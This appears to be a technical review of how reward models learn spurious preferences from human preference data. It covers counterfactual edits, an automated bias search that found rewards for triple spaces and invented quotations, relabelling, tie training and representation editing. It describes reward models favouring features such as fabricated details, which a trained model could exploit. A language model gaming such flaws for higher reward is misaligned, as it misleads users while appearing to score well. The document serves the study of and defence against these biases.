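Features that a sparse autoencoder finds in one dataset have no exact counterparts in another. Movva and colleagues therefore chose 12 fairly general features and had a language model judge which response showed more of each in 10,000 pairs per dataset. Direct, specific answers and structured formatting were generally preferred, but several other features had opposite effects in different datasets.

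| Feature | More likely to win | Less likely to win |
|---|---|---|
| Flippant joke instead of advice | Reddit, LMArena | HH-RLHF |
| Informal, expressive tone | LMArena | PRISM |
| Critical stance that stresses harms | Reddit | Community Alignment |

Informal tone had the largest effect of the 12 features in PRISM, and that effect was negative. The reversal between LMArena and PRISM rules out a preference that holds in every setting, but it doesn't make either result an artefact. An informal tone may seem disrespectful in PRISM's conversations about values and controversial subjects but suit many of the requests on LMArena, so both sets of labels could accurately reflect what people wanted.

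Differences in the responses may also explain some of the reversals, since the jokes in HH-RLHF come from early language models and may be less funny than those on Reddit. Researchers could separate the effect of the annotators from that of the responses by having one group of annotators judge pairs from both datasets.

Agreement between datasets is stronger evidence of a general preference than a pattern in one dataset, especially if the datasets differ in their prompts, responses and annotators. But it isn't proof, because annotators of different datasets may share a habit, such as judging an answer by its formatting when they are in a hurry.

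Analysts should also compare the size of the effect across datasets, not just count the datasets where it is significant. If an effect is 5 points in one dataset and 3 in another, each with a standard error of 2, only the first is significant at the 5% level. But the difference is 2 points with a standard error of 2.8, so there is little evidence that the datasets disagree.

### Collecting new labels where the data are thin

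When the existing data can't answer the question, an analyst can collect new comparisons designed for it. To test the advice about seeing a doctor, for instance, the analyst could gather 200 prompts about worrying symptoms and 200 about other things. For each prompt, annotators would compare a response with the advice to one without it, ideally an edited version of the same response. The analyst should decide in advance which result would count as a reversal.

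With 200 independent judgements, a 95% confidence interval extends about 7 points on either side of the win rate, which is easily narrow enough to tell 20% from 70%. Using many annotators helps keep the interval narrow. If 10 people judged 20 prompts each, with a correlation of 0.1 between one person's judgements, it would extend about 12 points on either side.

One precedent is Hosking and colleagues' experiment on assertiveness and complexity, which tested the specific suspicion that people take confident statements as true and complex language as a sign of knowledge.

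Asking annotators for their reasons cannot replace these checks. In PRISM, participants said how important qualities such as factuality had been to their choice. Chen and colleagues found that this stated importance was associated with how well participants thought the response had done on the same quality (a standardised association of 0.55), but had almost no association with the text features designed to measure that quality (0.01). People may accurately report that an answer seemed informative without realising that its length made it seem so.

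New annotators can also share the old ones' habits. To test for this, an analyst could have some of them work as usual and require others to check the facts and open every link. If a preference for responses with many citations disappears among those who check, annotators were probably using the number of citations as a shortcut. If it persists, people probably want more citations, at least on those prompts.

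## Which experiments on a reward model show that it has a systematic bias?

Checks on the labels can reveal an artefact in the data, but an analyst has to examine the reward model's scores to find out whether the model learned it. The obvious test, comparing the average scores of many responses with and without a feature, can show a large effect even when the model ignores that feature.

### Why average scores mislead

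Responses that have a given feature usually differ from the rest in other ways too. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a collection in which negative responses contain more typos. Suppose a reward model ignores sentiment but takes 2 points off any response with typos. If 40% of the negative responses and 10% of the positive ones have typos, the positive ones score 0.6 points higher on average, and the model appears to reward a positive tone. Scoring more responses from the same collection would not correct the error.

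Comparing responses to different prompts can also let the topic distort the averages, as in the earlier example of recipes and tax law. Reward models are especially prone to this because training does not fix their baseline score for each prompt.

An analyst can avoid the second problem by comparing only responses to the same prompt. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, considered defining bias this way but decided against it, partly because responses with a given feature may be too rare to sample. The comparison would also fail to separate the effect of sentiment from the effect of typos.

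Counterfactual pairs address both problems. The analyst takes one response and edits it so that the two versions differ, as far as possible, only in the feature. With $y_1$ for the version that has the feature and $y_0$ for the version that lacks it, the quantity of interest is the average treatment effect:

$$\text{ATE}=\text{average of } \big[r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_0)\big].$$

The result can depend on which responses the analyst edits. Removing existing lists may lower the score more than adding lists to other responses raises it, because people and language models tend to use lists where they fit. Reber and colleagues therefore estimate the two effects separately as well as together. To predict whether training will push a language model towards more lists, a developer should look mainly at the effect of adding them.

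### When does a preference count as a bias?

A preference for correct answers would also show up in counterfactual pairs, so the test needs a standard for what is undesirable. Wang and colleagues use a second model as a judge. They define a reward model's *bias strength* for a feature, $R(A)$, as the average score difference over the edited pairs. The judge sees the same pairs, and $J(A)$ is the share in which it prefers the version with the feature, with a tie counting as half. The feature is a bias if

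$$R(A)>0 \quad\text{and}\quad J(A)<0.5,$$

so that the reward model favours it and the judge does not.

Averaging the differences takes their size into account, unlike the counts of wins in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. But a few pairs can dominate an average. If a feature lowers the score by 0.1 in 90 pairs and raises it by 3 in the other 10, the bias strength is +0.21, even though the reward model prefers the version without the feature 90% of the time. Reporting both the average and the win rate is safer.

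Because the definition compares two separate averages, a feature can also count as a bias when the reward model and the judge agree on every pair. Suppose a feature improves 40% of responses and makes the rest slightly worse. The reward model adds 3 points in the first group and subtracts 0.5 in the second, and the judge prefers the feature only in the first group. Then $R(A)$ is 0.4 × 3 − 0.6 × 0.5 = +0.9 and $J(A)$ is 0.4, so the feature counts as a bias. An analyst can rule this out by counting the pairs on which the two models disagree.

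### An automated search

Wang and colleagues used this definition to search for biases in Skywork-V2-8B, a reward model built from Llama 3.1 8B that led the RewardBench 2 benchmark at the time. They wrote 20 topics, such as Python debugging and opinions on politicians, and had language models generate prompts for each. Six other language models then answered the prompts, and Skywork-V2-8B scored the answers.

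For each topic, the search worked like selective breeding:

1. A language model read several answers to the same prompt along with their scores, and suggested features that the high-scoring ones shared. The researchers did not mention biases, so that it would be less likely to repeat well-known ones.
2. Another model edited answers to add each feature, and the researchers measured $R(A)$ and $J(A)$ on a small batch of prompts.
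3. They kept the features with the best combinations of high $R(A)$ and low $J(A)$, and a language model wrote four variations of each.
4. After five rounds of testing, they took the ten best candidates to a validation set of new prompts.

With about 320 candidates per topic, some can score well by chance, so the researchers had to validate the best ones on new prompts. They used three models from different companies to edit the responses to these prompts, and corrected for the number of tests. After they removed duplicates and features that people would not find undesirable, 17 candidates from 7 of the 20 topics remained. They tested these again on another set of new prompts.

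Ten of the 17 candidates passed the test, which required a significant result with at least two of the three editing models for both the reward model and the judge.

| Feature added | Topic | Change in score with each editing model | Judge preferred the feature | Held up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triple spaces between words | Political opinions | +1.27, +1.20, +1.00 | 2%, 2%, 2% | Yes |
| Unsourced quotation from a named official | Made-up events | +1.29, +1.24, +1.10 | 18%, 14%, 8% | Yes |
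| Suggestion to see a mental health professional if distressed | Conspiracy theories | +2.80, +3.20, +2.46 | 21%, 26%, 17% | Yes |
| Encouragement to gather evidence | Conspiracy theories | +1.73, +2.08, −0.17 | 32%, 55%, 11% | Yes |
| "Hope this helps!" at the end | Python debugging | +0.96, +0.93, +0.88 | 50%, 50%, 50% | No |
| Long bullet points or paragraphs | Ideas for TikTok videos | +6.37, +0.27, +0.99 | 33%, 18%, 27% | No |

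The evidence that the reward model is biased towards triple spaces is very strong. They raised the score by 1.2, which corresponds to a 77% chance of winning on the Bradley–Terry scale, but the judge almost never chose the version with triple spaces. Adding "Hope this helps!" also raised the score reliably, but the judge was indifferent to it, so the reward model's preference for the phrase is real but does not meet the definition of a bias.

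The last row shows why a single editing model is not enough. One model's edits raised the score by more than 6 points, while the other models' edits raised it by 1 point or less, so most of the larger increase probably came from something else the first model changed.

The rule for passing is still somewhat lenient, because different editing models can satisfy its two conditions. When the feature was encouragement to gather evidence, the reward model favoured the second model's edits, but the judge did not clearly disfavour them. The judge disfavoured the third model's edits, but the reward model did not clearly favour them. Only the first model's edits met both conditions. The same is true of one other bias among the ten, describing the mistakes that get people caught acting unethically.

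A search like this also tends to find special cases of a broader bias. After the search found unsourced quotations, but before seeing the test results, the researchers wrote a more general feature of their own, which was specific false details about the made-up event. These details raised the score by 2.52 points, but the judge preferred them only 16% of the time.

The reward model may still have biases on the 13 topics where the search found none. In a separate test, Wang and colleagues planted known biases by adding points for features such as section headers. The first step of the search detected these most often when a fair share of the sampled responses had the feature and a fair share did not. The search can easily miss a feature that the sampled models rarely produce, although later rounds can find one by chance. For example, it reached triple spaces because a typo in one sampled response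 led to the candidate "spelling errors", then "repeated words", and then "extra spacing". The reward model penalised the first two.

### Does the preference hold on other topics?

A reward model can favour a feature on one topic and not on another. Wang and colleagues tested seven kinds of formatting on 512 prompts from a broad mixture and found that Skywork-V2-8B favoured only bold text. On 64 prompts asking for how-to guides, it also strongly favoured lists.

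A reward model's preference for numbered lists in how-to guides is probably appropriate, since numbered steps make instructions easier to follow. The model may have learned it from annotators who preferred lists for the same reason. If so, it learned a preference that depends on the topic, which is what a developer would want. The preference would be a bias if the model also favoured lists that made a guide worse, for example by splitting one simple instruction into five steps.

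Triple spaces are different because they don't improve an answer on any ordinary topic. After finding this bias on prompts about politics, the researchers measured it on all 20 topics, with 240 pairs for each. These are some of the results:

| Topic | Average change in score from triple spaces |
|---|---|
| Belief in a conspiracy theory | +2.37 |
| The model's consciousness | +2.31 |
| Political opinions | +1.39 |
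| Medical advice | +1.09 |
| How-to guides | +0.25 (not significant) |
| High-school mathematics | −1.42 |
| Python debugging | −2.20 |
| Explanation of a scientific concept | −2.34 |
| Workplace emails | −3.68 |

The effect was clearly positive on 11 topics and clearly negative on seven. The average over all 20 was only +0.07, so pooling the topics would have hidden the bias. The preference is systematic on the topics where it holds, but any claim about it should specify those topics.

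Other features are undesirable only in some contexts. In one of the conspiracy-theory examples, the user believes that the rapper Tupac Shakur is alive and hiding in Cuba, and the edited response suggests talking to a mental health professional if the topic is distressing. That suggestion could help someone who is in distress. Perhaps the reward model learned a sensible preference from conversations with distressed users and applied it too widely, but nobody has tested this explanation.

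An analyst could test it by adding the suggestion to responses on two sets of prompts, one where the suggestion is relevant and one where it is not. If the score rises only on the relevant prompts, the preference is appropriate. If it rises on both sets, the model is biased on the irrelevant prompts. The same design would show whether a reward model trained on Community Alignment penalises sustainability even when users ask for eco-friendly options.

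### When an edit changes more than the feature

A counterfactual pair is useful only if its two versions differ in little besides the feature being tested. Wang and colleagues told the editing models to make minimal changes and keep length and tone about the same. They found that, for 16 of the 17 features, more than 90% of the edited responses had the intended feature. GPT-5-mini gave at least 95% of each editing model's pairs a 9 or 10 out of 10 for changing nothing else. When a language model had to guess the feature from a pair, its guess was essentially right 93% of the time. These checks would catch careless edits, but language models did all the checking, and GPT-5-mini had also made some of the edits.

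Some of the published edits still clearly change more than the intended feature. In one example, the original response to a question about sneaking into a concert is a one-sentence refusal, and the edited version adds a second, much longer sentence about the mistakes that get people caught. Besides adding the feature, this edit makes the response longer and gives the user some information. A useful control would be to add a harmless sentence of the same length and see whether the score rises as much.

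Editing only one response in each pair to cut costs can cause a subtler problem. Few of the original responses had the features, so the researchers used the originals as the versions without the feature and edited only to create the versions with it. If an editing model also corrects a typo or smooths a clumsy sentence, only the edited version gets that improvement.

Reber and colleagues developed a remedy, which is to rewrite every response twice. If a response has the feature, a language model first removes it and then puts it back. The analyst compares the two rewritten versions and ignores the original. Suppose the feature is worth $t$ points, and everything that rewriting might disturb is worth $u$ points in the original and $v$ points after any rewrite:

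$$\begin{aligned}
\text{one rewrite:}\quad & (t+u)-v = t+(u-v),\\
\text{two rewrites:}\quad & (t+v)-v = t.
\end{aligned}$$

One experiment shows how comparing two rewrites cancels out the rewriter's unintended changes. Researchers measured the effect of starting a film review with a vowel, which should be close to zero. They added typos only to the reviews that started with a vowel. One such review scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant and corrected the typos without being asked, which raised the score to −5.6. When GPT-4o rewrote the review again to start with a vowel, the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite makes the vowel appear to lower the score by 2 points, but comparing the two rewrites correctly shows no effect.

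As the researchers added more typos, the estimates from simple averages and single rewrites became less accurate, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero. In another test, they used a sentiment classifier as the reward model and made long reviews increasingly likely to be positive. Simple averages showed a growing effect of length, the single-rewrite estimate drifted slightly in the negative direction, and the double-rewrite estimate didn't change.

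On real reward models, simple averages showed much larger effects of length, complexity and helpfulness than double rewriting did, and a smaller effect of sentiment. Reber and colleagues suggest that much of the well-known length bias may be an artefact of simple comparisons. They also compared the reward model FsfairX with a newer one whose developers had tried to remove its biases. The newer model's improvement on length was smaller than it first appeared, and the changes may have led it to penalise complexity.

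Despite the result on length, longer answers may still have an advantage in practice, because they often contain more information, and an edit that changes only the length leaves out that difference. Simple averages describe which responses score well. Rewriting isolates how much of that is due to length itself, which matters more for a claim about bias.

Double rewriting relies on two assumptions. The side effects of rewriting must be the same on average whether the language model adds or removes the feature, and they must change the reward by the same amount whether or not the feature is present. Suppose a language model makes the text more formal whenever it adds a list and less formal whenever it removes one. If lists add 0.3 points to the reward and formality adds 0.5, the estimated effect of lists will be 0.8 however many times the model rewrites the text, so someone still has to read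 the pairs to check for such side effects.

### Adding and removing the same feature

Another safeguard is to test each feature in both directions. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to explain why a reward model scored one response above another. Each explanation names a feature that only the higher-scoring response has. To test the explanation, a language model adds the feature to the lower-scoring response, which should raise its score, and removes it from the higher-scoring one, which should lower its score.

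Testing whether adding a feature raises the score and removing it lowers the score catches side effects that always push the score in the same direction. Suppose a feature is worth nothing, but every rewrite also polishes the text, which gains 0.5 points. Adding and removing the feature both raise the score, so the test rejects the claim that the reward model favours it. The test can also reject real effects that are smaller than the side effect. If the feature is worth 0.2 points, adding it gains 0.7, but removing it still gains 0.3. Half the difference between the two changes, (0.7 − 0.3)/2 = 0.2, recovers the right value if the polishing is worth the same both times.

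Before each edit, a language model finds the passages that show the feature, to keep the changes local. Removing a feature cleanly is harder than adding one. When the edits were made with only a plain instruction to rewrite, GPT-5-mini rated their quality 9.4 out of 10 for additions and 8.0 for removals. When the relevant passages were marked, the ratings rose to 9.6 and 9.3.

Explanations that sound plausible often fail the two-way test. GPT-4o's explanations passed only 35–38% of the time, depending on the reward model. He and colleagues then trained smaller language models to prefer explanations that had passed, which brought the rate to 38–48%. If edits moved scores up or down at random, about a quarter of the tests would still pass in both directions, so a single pass is weak evidence of a systematic preference. An analyst should repeat the test on many prompts before calling a preference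 systematic.

One example asks for the solution to 2v − 24 + 26 = 0, which is −1. The higher-scoring response works through several steps and reaches 24, while the lower-scoring one just states 4. Adding steps to the lower-scoring response raised its score by 1.3 points, and removing them from the higher-scoring one lowered its score by 3.6. The steps affected the score even though both answers were wrong. But showing the working is often good, so the two-way test can't establish that the preference for steps is undesirable.

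A feature can also have a real effect on scores but rarely change which response wins. *DynaCF* (2026) describes a test that removes superficial features, such as formatting or an emphatic tone, from the chosen response but not from the rejected one. It then records how much the gap between their scores changes and whether their ranking flips. If removing bold text lowers a response's score by 0.5 points, a response that was ahead by 2 points still wins, but one that was ahead by 0.3 loses. The test ignores the sign of the change in the gap, so the size of the change shows how sensitive the model is to the feature, but not whether the feature raises or lowers the score.

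### Who decides what is undesirable?

Wang and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as their judge instead of people. They expect the choice of judge to matter little because the biases they found are plainly undesirable. This argument is convincing for triple spaces, but less convincing for a response that opens by promising objective analysis without political bias. The judge preferred responses with that opening 36–41% of the time, and another capable judge might find it harmless.

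A search tends to miss a bias that the judge shares with the reward model. For example, the chatbots that served as judges in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* usually preferred the more agreeable version of a response. A search that relied on them would tend to discard flattery as a candidate, because $J(A)$ would be above 0.5. A judge with a bias that the reward model lacks can cause a false positive. If the judge marks down all parenthetical remarks, a reward model that rewards the useful ones will look biased.

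People can check the judge, but their labels have the same problems as preference data. Random errors pull the result towards an even split, so detecting a mild dislike takes more judgements, though a handful would be enough for triple spaces.

Habits that human judges share are harder to deal with because collecting more judgements doesn't remove them. An invented quotation from an official may impress people who don't look it up, so a panel working quickly could approve a feature that careful readers would reject. People who judge such pairs need instructions and time to check the facts. It also helps to report how much they agree with one another, and to have them judge a sample of pairs on which the reward model and the automatic judge agree, since a bias common to both would not show up as a disagreement.

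### Did the labels cause the bias?

Even a convincing set of counterfactual pairs can show that a reward model has a bias without showing where the bias came from. For example, triple spaces are probably rare in preference data, so it would be surprising if the model had learned from annotators' choices to give higher scores to responses that contain them.

Training different base models on identical data provides the best evidence that biases can have sources other than the preference data. Christian and colleagues tracked the gap between their Llama and Gemma reward models during training on about 77,000 pairs. The gap narrowed at first, then stabilised about a third of the way through without closing. In their experiments, overcoming it took roughly 100,000 pairs or more. A Qwen-based reward model still differed from both after 100,000 pairs. *One Bias After Another* (2026) allows a similar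 comparison, because three of the five reward models it tests share a training pipeline but not a base model.

To show that labels caused a bias, a researcher has to change them and retrain the reward model. The cleanest experiment is to train the same base model on the original data and on a copy without the suspected pattern, then compare how strong the bias is in each case. Repeating each training run several times shows how much the result varies by chance. Training on a third copy, with the same number of unrelated pairs removed, shows whether the loss of data alone would have had the same effect.

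Correcting a bias by adding new pairs is weaker evidence, since the new pairs could counteract the bias whatever its source. These experiments also need a comparison group trained on ordinary preference data. He et al. fine-tuned a reward model on pairs in which they had added a suspected superficial feature to the rejected response. Its accuracy on a benchmark of such tricks rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. But the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so about 70% of the improvement didn't depend on targeting those features.

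In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) traced a change in behaviour to particular labels. They trained a reward model on 74,508 Skywork pairs and tested it on RM-Bench, a benchmark that presents right and wrong answers in plainer and more elaborate styles. The model chose the right answer 87.6% of the time when that answer was more elaborate, but only 42.4% when the wrong answer was. They estimated how each training pair affected these results, reweighted the pairs accordingly and retrained the model. Accuracy then rose to 56.6% when the wrong answer was more elaborate, but fell to 73.6% when the right answer was.

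The new weights lowered accuracy from 96.3% to 52.2% on safety questions that the model should answer, in cases where the right answer was also the more elaborate one. The researchers suspected 2,112 training pairs in which the rejected response was a refusal and the chosen one was at least twice as long. These pairs had an average weight of 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the whole dataset, and the method had reversed the labels of 27% of them. When the researchers reset these pairs' weights to 1 and retrained, accuracy fell by 13.3 points instead of 44.1, and the improvement on the harder comparisons remained.

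This is good evidence that labels in less than 3% of the data were responsible for most of the side effect, but it doesn't show that labels alone determine a model's biases. The same set of weights raised accuracy on the harder comparisons by 16.0 points for a smaller Gemma model and 13.6 for a larger one, but by only 2.8 for a Llama model. Wang, Donoway and Murfet therefore treat a bias as a product of both the data and the learning process. A developer who removes a bias by changing the labels would need to repeat the test after switching base models.

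## What should be done about artefacts when a reward model is trained?

Changing the labels is only one of several remedies for a misleading pattern, and a remedy that fixes one fault can make another worse.

| Fault | Remedy that fits | Remedy that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Random label noise | More labels, or a training loss that allows for random flips | Flipping every label that looks doubtful |
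| Directional label noise | New labels from people who have time to check | More labels from the same hurried annotators |
| Topic-specific artefact | More prompts on which the feature matters | Flipping the existing labels |
| A genuine preference that the developer doesn't want the model to learn | Relabelling or removing the pairs that express it | More labels from the same people |
| A bias inherited from the pretrained model | Counterfactual pairs, or an edit to the reward model | Cleaning the labels |

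### Collecting data that can separate the causes

Collecting more data doesn't remove an artefact if the new pairs have the same kinds of prompts, responses and annotators. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) shows why, using a simplified model whose scores are weighted sums of features. Some features determine quality, while others, which the paper calls spurious, only happen to accompany winning responses.

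Suppose there is one feature of each type. For every pair, subtract the rejected response's value from the chosen one's. Let $\mu_c$ be the average difference in quality, $\mu_s$ the average difference in the spurious feature, and $\rho$ the average product of the two differences, with both scaled so that their average square is 1. If score differences are small, the researchers' solution gives the spurious feature a weight proportional to

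$$\frac{\mu_s-\rho\,\mu_c}{1-\rho^2}.$$

Suppose $\mu_c$ is 0.4 and chosen responses lead on the spurious feature by 0.2 on average. If the feature is unrelated to quality, its weight is 0.2, half that of quality. More pairs of the same kind make the estimates of these averages more precise but leave the weight at 0.2. If $\rho$ is 0.5 instead, the weight is zero, because the feature's correlation with quality fully explains the lead of chosen responses on that feature.

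The formula also shows why evening out a feature's wins and losses isn't enough. If a developer removes the lead of 0.2 but leaves $\rho$ at 0.5, the weight becomes −0.27 and the model penalises the feature. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) describes a way to cancel the average difference in style, but acknowledges that a correlation between style and facts can still affect the result. A better design makes the feature equally common in good and poor answers.

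Avoiding a topic-specific artefact requires preference data that also includes the feature on prompts where it is relevant. In the earlier example, a theme wins 14% of comparisons when it is irrelevant and 70% when it is relevant. If only 1% of the pairs have relevant prompts, a reward model that learns this difference has an average training loss just 0.008 lower than one that applies the same penalty everywhere. If 30% do, the advantage is 0.15, about 19 times as large.

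Movva and colleagues advise developers who find such an association to sample responses that guard against it. For Community Alignment, this could mean adding prompts from people who want eco-friendly products. Developers could also ask the language model for diverse values only when values could reasonably change the answer, so that most website tutorials would not mention renewable energy. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) argues more generally for targeted interventions during data collection, because of the limits of purely observational data.

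The responses should come from many language models. If one model writes every chosen response and another writes every rejected one, any verbal habit of the first model predicts the label perfectly. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) argues that spurious features are more likely when few pairs of models generate the data. It compares training on data from one pair of models with training on data from a larger pool, with the same prompts and underlying difference in quality. The trained models' accuracy at ranking the pairs differed by about 27% between the two settings, which suggests that they were learning something specific to the generators.

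Several people should judge at least some of the same pairs, because one label can't show whether others would have disagreed. This uses labels that could have covered new prompts, so a developer might do it only for a random subset. The developer might also have each person repeat a few judgements. The records should include an anonymous identifier for each annotator, how they were recruited and instructed, the topic of the prompt and the model that wrote each response. Without these records, nobody can later check whether a pattern came from a few people or from one model.

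### Holding out whole groups

Developers usually test a reward model on a random held-out sample of pairs, which contains the same artefacts as the training data. If a theme is relevant to 1% of prompts, a model that marks that theme down everywhere loses only about 0.4 percentage points of accuracy on a random sample, but 40 points on the relevant prompts alone.

Holding out whole groups makes the test more demanding:

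| Held-out group | What a fall in accuracy may indicate | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Topics | A rule that works only on the training topics | An artefact that the held-out topics share |
| Annotators | A habit or taste of particular people | A habit that nearly everyone has |
| Source models | Reliance on the style of familiar language models | A style that all the models share |

Lower accuracy on a held-out group may also mean that its pairs are harder to judge. Moving some of these pairs into the training data, as Geva and colleagues did, helps tell the two explanations apart.

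Tests on other topics can also show that a bias has spread. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) added gender bias to preference labels about job recommendations. They trained ordinary reward models on these labels, used the reward models to select responses, and fine-tuned language models on the selected responses. The language models then made more stereotyped recommendations of both jobs and films, although the training contained no film recommendations.

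### Relabelling and removing pairs

On LMArena, visitors' votes against refusals were sincere, but a developer may not want a model to learn from them. Movva and colleagues flipped the labels of up to 1,000 pairs with the largest values of the refusal feature, so that the refusal became the preferred response. They trained a 3-billion-parameter reward model on the data and tested it on RewardBench 2, where random guessing scores 25%. Accuracy on safety questions rose from 8.9% with the original labels to 46.2% with 1,000 flipped, while accuracy in the other areas stayed within the original model's 95% confidence interval.

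The flips worked because, in most of these pairs, one response correctly refused a toxic request and the other produced the content, so the developer could tell which should win without knowing more about the visitor. But safety accuracy was still below 50%, and some refusals on LMArena were responses to harmless requests. Developers should therefore read a sample of the pairs before flipping them, and test separately whether the new model favours unnecessary refusals.

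The same treatment would be wrong for the sustainability artefact. In the earlier example of the formal outfit, flipping the label that favoured the black tuxedo would reward a response for bringing up second-hand clothes when the user wanted something else. It would also provide no information about users who want sustainable clothes. The developer can keep the existing labels but needs to add contrasting examples in which sustainability is relevant.

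Automatic cleaning methods usually look for any label that seems wrong, not for one known feature. *Clean First, Align Later* compares 13 methods on four datasets. Each method flags suspicious pairs and either removes them or flips their labels. In the most successful one, six public reward models vote on every pair, and the developer removes the pair if more than half of the models disagree with its label. The table gives the average score that a separate reward model assigned to responses from language models trained on the cleaned data.

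| Treatment | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Majority vote, remove | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Majority vote, flip | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| GPT-4o as judge, remove | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| GPT-4o as judge, flip | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |

The benchmark's five label-flipping methods scored lower than no cleaning in 17 of 20 cases across the four datasets. Flipping a correct label adds false evidence, while removing it only loses a pair, so flipping is better than removal only if most of the flagged labels are wrong. That is unlikely when much of the disagreement reflects taste. But removal also hurt on PKU-SafeRLHF, where removing only the pairs that all six models voted against lowered the score from 6.32 to 3.27.

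These scores may overstate the benefit of cleaning. Removing labels that conflict with reward models' scores makes the data agree more with reward models, and a reward model then evaluates the result. In a partly independent check, GPT-4o judged responses from models trained on data cleaned by majority-vote removal to be at least as good as responses from models trained on the original data in 65–77% of comparisons. But because ties count as successes, an unchanged model would probably also score above 50%.

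The vote and the judge may each miss a topic-specific artefact. The labels on the tuxedo and the website tutorial are correct, so a good detector should not flag them.

### Losses that allow for random errors

Another approach keeps every label but changes the training loss. A noise-robust loss applies the earlier formula for labels flipped at random at a rate $e$, $\tilde p=(1-2e)\,p+e$, to the reward model's preference probability before comparing it with the labels. With a flip rate of 20%, an observed win rate of 68% then gives an estimate of (0.68 − 0.20)/0.60 = 80%, the correct preference in the earlier example. The method needs a good estimate of $e$, and some labels must really be random errors. If it treats a minority taste as noise, it will exaggerate the majority's preference.

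The same correction can't remove directional noise. In the earlier example of two equally good responses, an annotator habit makes the one with a list win 55% of the time, so about 5% of the labels are wrong. Correcting the loss as if these errors were random gives an estimated preference of (0.55 − 0.05)/0.90 = 55.6%. The bias grows slightly because the correction widens every lead, whatever its cause. Similarly, an assumed flip rate of 10% would turn a theme's observed win rate of 33% into 29%.

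Moya and colleagues draw the same distinction in their review of earlier work. They say that noise-aware losses deal with random or adversarial failures, but not features that systematically accompany the preferred response.

A training loss can correct for an annotator's habit if the developer knows its direction and size. In the list example, 10% of judgements automatically favour the list, so the corrected preference rate for the list is (0.55 − 0.10)/0.90 = 50%. Measuring that 10% requires a separate experiment, such as having careful annotators judge the same pairs again.

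### Adding counterfactual pairs

Developers can also add pairs designed to weaken an unwanted preference. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* took training pairs in which neither response had a particular feature, such as jargon. It used GPT-4o to rewrite the rejected response with the feature added, and labelled the original chosen response as better than the rewritten one. It then fine-tuned reward models on these pairs and some ordinary ones from LMArena.

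*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* reports that average disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The average gap between how often models and people preferred the version with more of the feature fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Disagreement fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length. Average scores on RewardBench barely changed.

In these added pairs, the feature appears only in rejected responses. In Moya and colleagues' terms, $\mu_s$ is negative in the new data, which can teach a model to penalise the feature instead of ignoring it. A more balanced design would also add the feature to the chosen response in an equal number of pairs, as long as the edit does not make the chosen response worse than the rejected one.

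Counterfactual pairs can also address a topic-specific artefact if people label them and the labels depend on the prompt. For example, annotators should often prefer the version that stresses sustainability when the user wants eco-friendly options, and the other version when the theme distracts from the request. Automatically marking the sustainability version as worse in every pair would reinforce the artefact.

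### Training on ties

Moya and colleagues propose adding ties to the training data, which are pairs of equally good responses that differ in a spurious feature. The winner of each tie is chosen at random, so the feature doesn't predict which response wins. A model that relies on the feature will make confident predictions about random labels, which raises its training loss.

If the feature is unrelated to quality and score differences are small, adding ties multiplies its weight by

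$$\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+(1-\alpha)k},$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of ordinary pairs, and $k$ is the average squared difference in the feature among ties, relative to ordinary pairs. If a quarter of the data are ties and $k$ is 5, the weight falls to 0.75/(0.75 + 1.25) = 37.5% of its original value. The weight on quality doesn't change, because the two responses in a tie have the same quality.

The researchers tested the method on artificial hotel recommendations. Price, distance and rating determined which hotel was better, while irrelevant details, such as lobby size and building age, correlated with quality in the training data. They fine-tuned language models on the pairs without a separate reward model.

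| Test data | Accuracy with ordinary training | Accuracy with ties added |
|---|---|---|
| Same correlations as in training | 92.3% | 92.4% |
| Correlations removed | 74.0% | 82.9% |
| Correlations reversed | 64.2% | 86.7% |

In a simpler experiment with a small neural network, accuracy under reversed correlations stayed at about 25% no matter how much ordinary data the researchers added, but rose to about 70% with ties.

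Some ties are more useful than others. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) first train a model on ordinary pairs, then select the ties on which it most strongly prefers one response, since a tie on which the model is already indifferent would teach it nothing. On a similar hotel task with reversed correlations, 500 ties selected this way gave 92.1% accuracy, compared with 74.6% for 500 random ones. On another task, where the irrelevant feature was the number of emojis, accuracy was 68.4% with selected ties and 59.3% with random ones.

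The researchers constructed these ties by changing details they knew to be irrelevant. With natural responses, a strong preference within a supposed tie could instead mean that one response is actually better. Selecting the strongest preferences would then concentrate these mislabelled pairs in the training data. Neither paper resolves how to build reliable ties on a large scale.

A discussion under *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, a post on the forum LessWrong about the first paper, describes a related limit. Suppose careful annotators consider two responses equal, but hurried ones usually choose the one with more citations. Training on this pair as a tie can reduce the model's reliance on the hurried judgement, but it can't correct an error that the careful annotators share.

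Ties are therefore best for features that should never matter, such as triple spaces. They don't suit mentions of sustainability, because a website tutorial that dwells on renewable energy is worse than one that answers the question, and a user who asks for eco-friendly products shouldn't get a random choice between responses with and without them.

### Changing the reward model itself

*One Bias After Another* describes a correction that requires no retraining, called mechanistic reward shaping. Before a reward model gives a score, it represents the response internally as a list of numbers, $h$. To correct for length, researchers average these lists over long correct answers and over short correct answers to the same questions. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, is a direction $d$ associated with length. They then remove that direction from every response:

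$$h_{\text{new}}=h-(d\cdot h)\,d.$$

The model calculates its score from $h_{\text{new}}$. For example, if $h$ is (3, 4) and $d$ is (1, 0), the new representation is (0, 4).

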